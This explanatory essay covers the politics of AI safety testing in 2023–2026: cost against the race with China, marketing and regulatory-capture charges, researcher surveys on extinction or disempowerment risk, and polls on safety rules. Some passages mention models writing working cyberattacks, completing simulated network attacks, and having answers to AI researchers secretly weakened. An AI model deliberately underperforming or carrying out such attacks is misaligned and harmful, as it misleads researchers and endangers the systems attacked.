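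How much safety testing threatens the American lead over China depends on how much computing power and time it takes. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that safety regulation adds at most 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model, while the United States has about ten times China's computing power. A 2% overhead would reduce that advantage from 10 times to 9.8 times. OpenAI reports a 20% overhead for monitoring some of its training, and if that applied to all American computing, the advantage would still be 8.3 times. But extra chips can't shorten a laboratory trial that takes three months.

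The four reasons can also lead to different decisions about the same result. Suppose testers find that a model can write working attacks on a common operating system. A company that mainly fears catastrophe would hold the model back. A company that wants to be trusted would publish the finding along with a fix. A government that wants to stay ahead might keep the result secret and give the model to its own hackers.

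### Official language, from 2023 to 2026

Two open letters shaped public discussion of AI safety in 2023. The March letter called for a pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's newest model at the time, and the extinction statement followed in May. Governments adopted some of the same language. The G7 wrote a voluntary code of conduct that covered tests for biological threats and for models that copy themselves. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, and Britain and the United States each set up a safety institute.

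By the Paris summit of February 2025, the focus had shifted to AI's opportunities. US Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety", and the American and British governments refused to sign the summit's statement. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. That summer the G7 issued a statement on AI and prosperity that, Kraus found, does not contain the word "safety".

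Kraus attributes much, but not all, of the change to the Trump administration. Governments, like companies, become less cautious when they fear losing to a rival. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing European rules for general-purpose AI, about 18 months after proposing such rules itself. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, a former French minister, warned that compliance costs could kill the company.

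The new language had a limited effect on testing. A year after changing its name, the British institute was still running simulated network attacks with Mythos Preview. But it had also said it would no longer focus on bias, which in 2023 it had promised to study. The choice of tests changed as the official reason for testing shifted from safety in general to security.

There was a similar gap between President Trump's words and his policy in 2026. On September 14, two days after Amodei's call for pacing, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On September 29 he announced a voluntary agreement with technology executives. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), the executives promised outside safety assessments and stricter internal controls, in place of new federal rules. In early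 November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China.

Two weeks after dismissing the fear behind safety testing, he accepted testing that companies volunteer for. He still did not support regulation. Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

Political pressure probably contributed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His warning was viewed 142 million times on X, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses the race with China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Midterm elections were weeks away, so politicians could worry about voters' fear of AI even if they didn't share it.

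### Charges of marketing and regulatory capture

Axios points out that a company looks either hypocritical or keen on publicity when it warns that its product could be catastrophic while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to improve it.

Altman complained of "fear-based marketing" in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's chief revenue officer told staff in a memo that month that Anthropic's story was "built on fear". The theory is that customers will assume a model dangerous enough to frighten governments is good enough to buy. The charge is awkward coming from Altman, who in 2015 called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That doesn't make him wrong about Anthropic, but the outside tests of Mythos Preview are better evidence, and they suggest that the publicity had some basis.

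In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, responded to Clark's talk about appropriate fear with a more serious accusation, that Anthropic was using fear to pursue *regulatory capture*. This means getting governments to write rules that favour a company over its competitors. Regulation can favour large companies. For example, a rule that costs every developer $10 million a year would take 0.02% of the revenue of a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up with $20 million.

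Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so most start-ups escape them. The endorsement is some evidence against the claim that Anthropic supports regulation to crush small rivals, although the law could still hurt large rivals that find the rules harder to meet.

OpenAI's record fits the accusation even less well. According to Platformer, the company lobbied against an earlier California safety bill and tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act. It also backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for serious harm if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. This could still count as capture, but the company is seeking weak rules for itself rather than strict rules for others.

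Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who champions open models, has collected the possible motives. His letter in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* lists these incentives to spread fear:

- Large developers can persuade governments to burden competitors, including those that give models away.
- Entrepreneurs can impress investors with the power of their technology.
- Alarming claims attract attention cheaply.
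- Companies and politicians can present themselves as saviours.
- Businesses that help others comply with rules gain customers when there are more rules.

Ng also describes how a sincere person might drift into exaggeration. Someone gives a mild warning, is praised, gives a stronger one, and then feels obliged to stay consistent. The list shows that people could profit from fear, but Ng gives little evidence of how many do. He admits that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says he prefers to argue about what a policy would do.

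In a 2026 letter, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng objects to groups that test which messages turn people against AI and then spread the ones that work. He compares the result to fear of nuclear power, which he blames for millions of early deaths from the pollution of other fuels. When messages are selected this way, how often people hear about a danger is an unreliable sign of how serious it is. But a tested message can still describe a real danger, as health agencies' tested warnings about smoking do.

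Matthew Petti, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, criticises the effects of fear of AI more than the motives behind it. He thinks many researchers hold an almost religious belief that superintelligence will soon replace humanity, and that their fear leads them to favour keeping AI in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly. He argues that a ban on uncontrolled research would deprive the public of knowledge about AI and of tools to defend against it.

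Some events support Petti's worry about secrecy. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to chosen organisations, and it secretly weakened some of Fable 5's answers to AI researchers. But after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let outsiders examine its records and published its mistakes, so the public learned more. Fear can lead a company to withhold a model or to share more with outsiders, so Petti's objection applies to particular remedies, not to safety testing itself. Requiring companies to publish test results would reduce the secrecy that worries him.

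Other critics suspect that talk of safety is a way to avoid rules. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) calls Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and sees no substantial sign that Anthropic is restraining its development. By contrast, Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the claim that safety warnings are a paid campaign, but concedes that well-funded groups also promote the warnings.

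### Scott Alexander's reply

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the stories about marketing, distraction and capture with three arguments.

People outside the companies also worry. Alexander cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. He also cites Yoshua Bengio, who turned to campaigning in 2023, and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that year to warn about AI. Both have won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Kokotajlo risked a fortune to speak freely after leaving OpenAI.

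This is strong evidence that the worry doesn't depend on a salary from an AI company. It is weaker evidence that insiders and outsiders worry equally, which Alexander also claims, because the survey was not designed to compare them. People who resign in protest are the most worried members of a large workforce. Coxon may have given up millions of dollars in shares, as Alexander thinks, but Axios notes that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months. Yann LeCun, the third of the pioneers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, is not worried. He runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so his view is open to the same suspicion of self-interest as Amodei's.

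Second, the leaders gave these warnings before they had companies to promote. Amodei took part in a debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he hoped to get competing AI organisations to cooperate on safety. Altman's 2015 warning also came before he had a company to promote.

The dates make it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fear to sell Claude, but they can't show how a company uses a sincere belief. Someone can believe for 13 years that AI is dangerous and still time an announcement to please investors.

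Alexander's third argument is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Public opinion partly supports this. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. An industry that wanted customers and permission to build data centres would not choose that result. However, a campaign that hurts the industry can still help one company if buyers conclude that its product is the most powerful or the most carefully made.

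### A self-interested warning can be true

Even if a company is known to exaggerate the dangers of its AI for money, its model might still be able to break into a hospital's computer systems. The company's motive affects how much people can learn from its warning, and a short calculation shows how much.

In a hypothetical example, one model in ten is dangerous. An honest company warns about 90% of its dangerous models and, by mistake, 10% of its safe ones. Out of 100 models, it warns about nine dangerous ones and nine safe ones, so a warning raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 50%. A company that likes publicity warns about 90% of its dangerous models and 60% of its safe ones. It warns about nine dangerous models and 54 safe ones, so a warning raises the chance only to about 14%. If a company warns about every model, a warning leaves the chance at 10%.

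People who discover a selfish motive behind a warning about AI should move back towards what they believed before hearing it, but they shouldn't become less worried than they were then. The same reasoning applies to reassurance. Huang would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed, so his confidence is weak evidence about the risk, but his motive is no reason to be more worried than before he spoke.

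*Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026) accepts that the people giving warnings are sincere but argues that they are wrong. Sharp points out that biological weapons are hard to make, that launching nuclear weapons requires several people, and that banks keep backups no network can reach. Outsiders can check such claims regardless of anyone's motives. He is less persuasive when he dismisses leading AI developers as "zealous ideologues", which is an argument about character. He also cites the old alarm over GPT-2, and a record of early warnings is a fair reason to demand evidence for the next one.

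If the British institute can make a model complete a simulated attack in a repeatable test, it no longer matters much whether the model's maker wanted publicity.

### What AI researchers and company staff expect

The survey Alexander cites is part of a series led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. By Alexander's account, over half of the 1,580 researchers who answered in 2024 put the chance at 10% or more, and 72% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. Because the question included disempowerment, a respondent could have been thinking of a future in which people survive but have lost control.

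Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart also asked about such outcomes in their previous survey, which had 2,778 respondents in 2023. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance. On the version quoted above, which 1,321 people answered, the median was 5% and the average was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high estimates. A newspaper could truthfully report that the typical researcher sees a one-in-20 risk, or that researchers on average see a risk of one in six.

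Researchers answer differently when the question is open. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey that asked researchers to name the dangers that worried them. Most of the more than 4,000 respondents did not mention the end of the world, and common answers included misinformation, lost jobs and surveillance. This result is compatible with the probability estimates, because a researcher who puts extinction at 5% when asked may well think first of a harm that is already happening.

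Who is asked matters even more than how the question is worded. Kestin and Soares put nearly the same question to the audience at their Harvard event before the talk, and the average answer was 50.5%. People who attend a talk about extinction are not typical. Surveys of researchers can have a milder form of this bias if worried researchers are more likely to reply.

Company staff differ from the public mainly in how much they expect AI to do. In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own employees mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by then.

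These beliefs affect how much a delay seems to cost. Anthropic's model derived economic growth from each person's answers, and the median for 2030 was 5.4% among the public and 17.1% among staff, according to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). If the economy would otherwise grow by 2%, reaching those rates a month late would leave it about 0.3% smaller using the public's median and 1.2% smaller using the staff's. An Anthropic employee therefore has reason to put the cost of a month of testing four times as high as an ordinary American would. Employees may also see a larger danger, because they expect more capable systems, but the survey measured neither their view of the risk nor their support for testing. People who own shares in an AI company may also be inclined to expect a lot from it.

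### Support for rules that slow AI down

Pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans to choose between safety and speed in AI development, and respondents choose safety by a wide margin. Some polls include the risk of falling behind China in the question. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports one such poll from Fox News, and *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) reports another from the polling firm Change Research. The AI Policy Institute tested many versions of the question in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

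| Poll | Date and sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | April–May 2025, US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% rules, 9% speed |
| Fox News (Balara) | December 2025, registered voters | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
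| Change Research (Swartz) | April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules even if the US may lose its lead to China, or fewer rules | Majority for stricter rules |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Support or oppose mandatory safety testing before release | 71% support, 13% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026, 1,202 US adults | Require independent safety standards even if they slow AI development | 86% support, 9% oppose |

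Five organisations found the same result, so it is unlikely to come from one odd sample. The AI Policy Institute campaigns on this subject and recruited volunteers from online panels, so its figures deserve more caution than Gallup's, but they support the same conclusion. Gallup also found support in both parties, with 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanting to keep safety rules.

People are much less sure whom to trust with those rules. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a survey of 5,119 adults in which 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies. This distrust helps explain why independent testers are so popular.

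### How wording moves the answers

Two polls from the same week in September 2026 show how much results depend on the question asked. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) asked 2,140 adults about the pace of development, and 64% called it too fast. Quinnipiac asked what companies should do, and 77% chose to slow down or stop. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the 13-point gap, since each poll had a margin of about three points. Quinnipiac's option to stop included the words "until their safety can be evaluated", which gave respondents a reason to choose it, while AP-NORC's question offered no reason.

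Pollsters can also change a result by offering a "not sure" option. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) recorded 63% for "too quickly", almost the same as the AP-NORC poll. But 16% of Pew's respondents were "not sure", and only 19% thought the pace was about right, compared with 27% in the AP-NORC poll. Perhaps some people with no opinion pick the middle answer when "not sure" isn't offered.

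Summaries can make similar survey results look far apart. Gallup reported in 2025 that 79% of Americans thought it important for the country to have more advanced AI than others. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% think American leadership is "extremely or very" important and another 34% think it is "somewhat" important, for a total of 77%. Politicians can therefore cite the 79% or the 43% to support opposite claims about whether voters care about the race.

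Support for oversight also depends on the alternative people are offered. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% for national-security tests of the most capable models to 78% for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. The institute emphasises that oversight was the more popular option every time, but the 19-point range means that no single percentage measures what the public thinks about regulating AI.

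Support for banning local data centres depended on the alternative offered. When the only alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, 57% of respondents wanted a ban. Support fell to 38% when the alternative included safety rules, protection against extreme risks and retraining for workers. Many people who say they want to stop AI may therefore object to careless development, and would accept development that includes safety tests.

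### Support without a price

None of these polls measures how much people would give up for testing. The phrase "even if it slows down AI development" doesn't specify how large the slowdown would be, so one respondent may picture a chatbot arriving two weeks late and another a cancer drug arriving five years late. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep, so respondents may also have had different rules in mind.

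Respondents also give up nothing by supporting a safety measure in a poll. People can easily agree that powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch, as 86% did in the AI Policy Institute's poll, when they aren't told what it would cost or whether engineers know how to build one. The same people might object if safety work meant a higher subscription price or a long wait for a better product.

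People's behavior is only a rough check on what they say in surveys. About half of American adults use chatbots, although nearly two thirds think AI is advancing too quickly. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in under a year. People can use AI and still want it tested, just as drivers want brake inspections. But the figures suggest that worry has not made most people give up much convenience.

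A delay would also hurt some people more than others. Healthy people can support delaying a medicine that someone else needs and lose little themselves. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that only 17% of Americans expected AI to be good for the country over ten years, but 57% expected it to benefit medical research.

To measure willingness to pay, a pollster could randomly assign people to groups and show each group a different price. Each group would choose between today's testing and a stricter programme that adds $1, $5 or $20 a month to a chatbot subscription. A second experiment could ask about delaying a treatment for a named disease by one month, six months or two years for testing, and state how much the tests would reduce the chance of a serious accident. If support fell from 80% to 30% as the delay grew, most people would accept a short delay but not a long one. Letting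 people choose between real subscriptions at different prices would be better still, because they would have to pay the price they chose.
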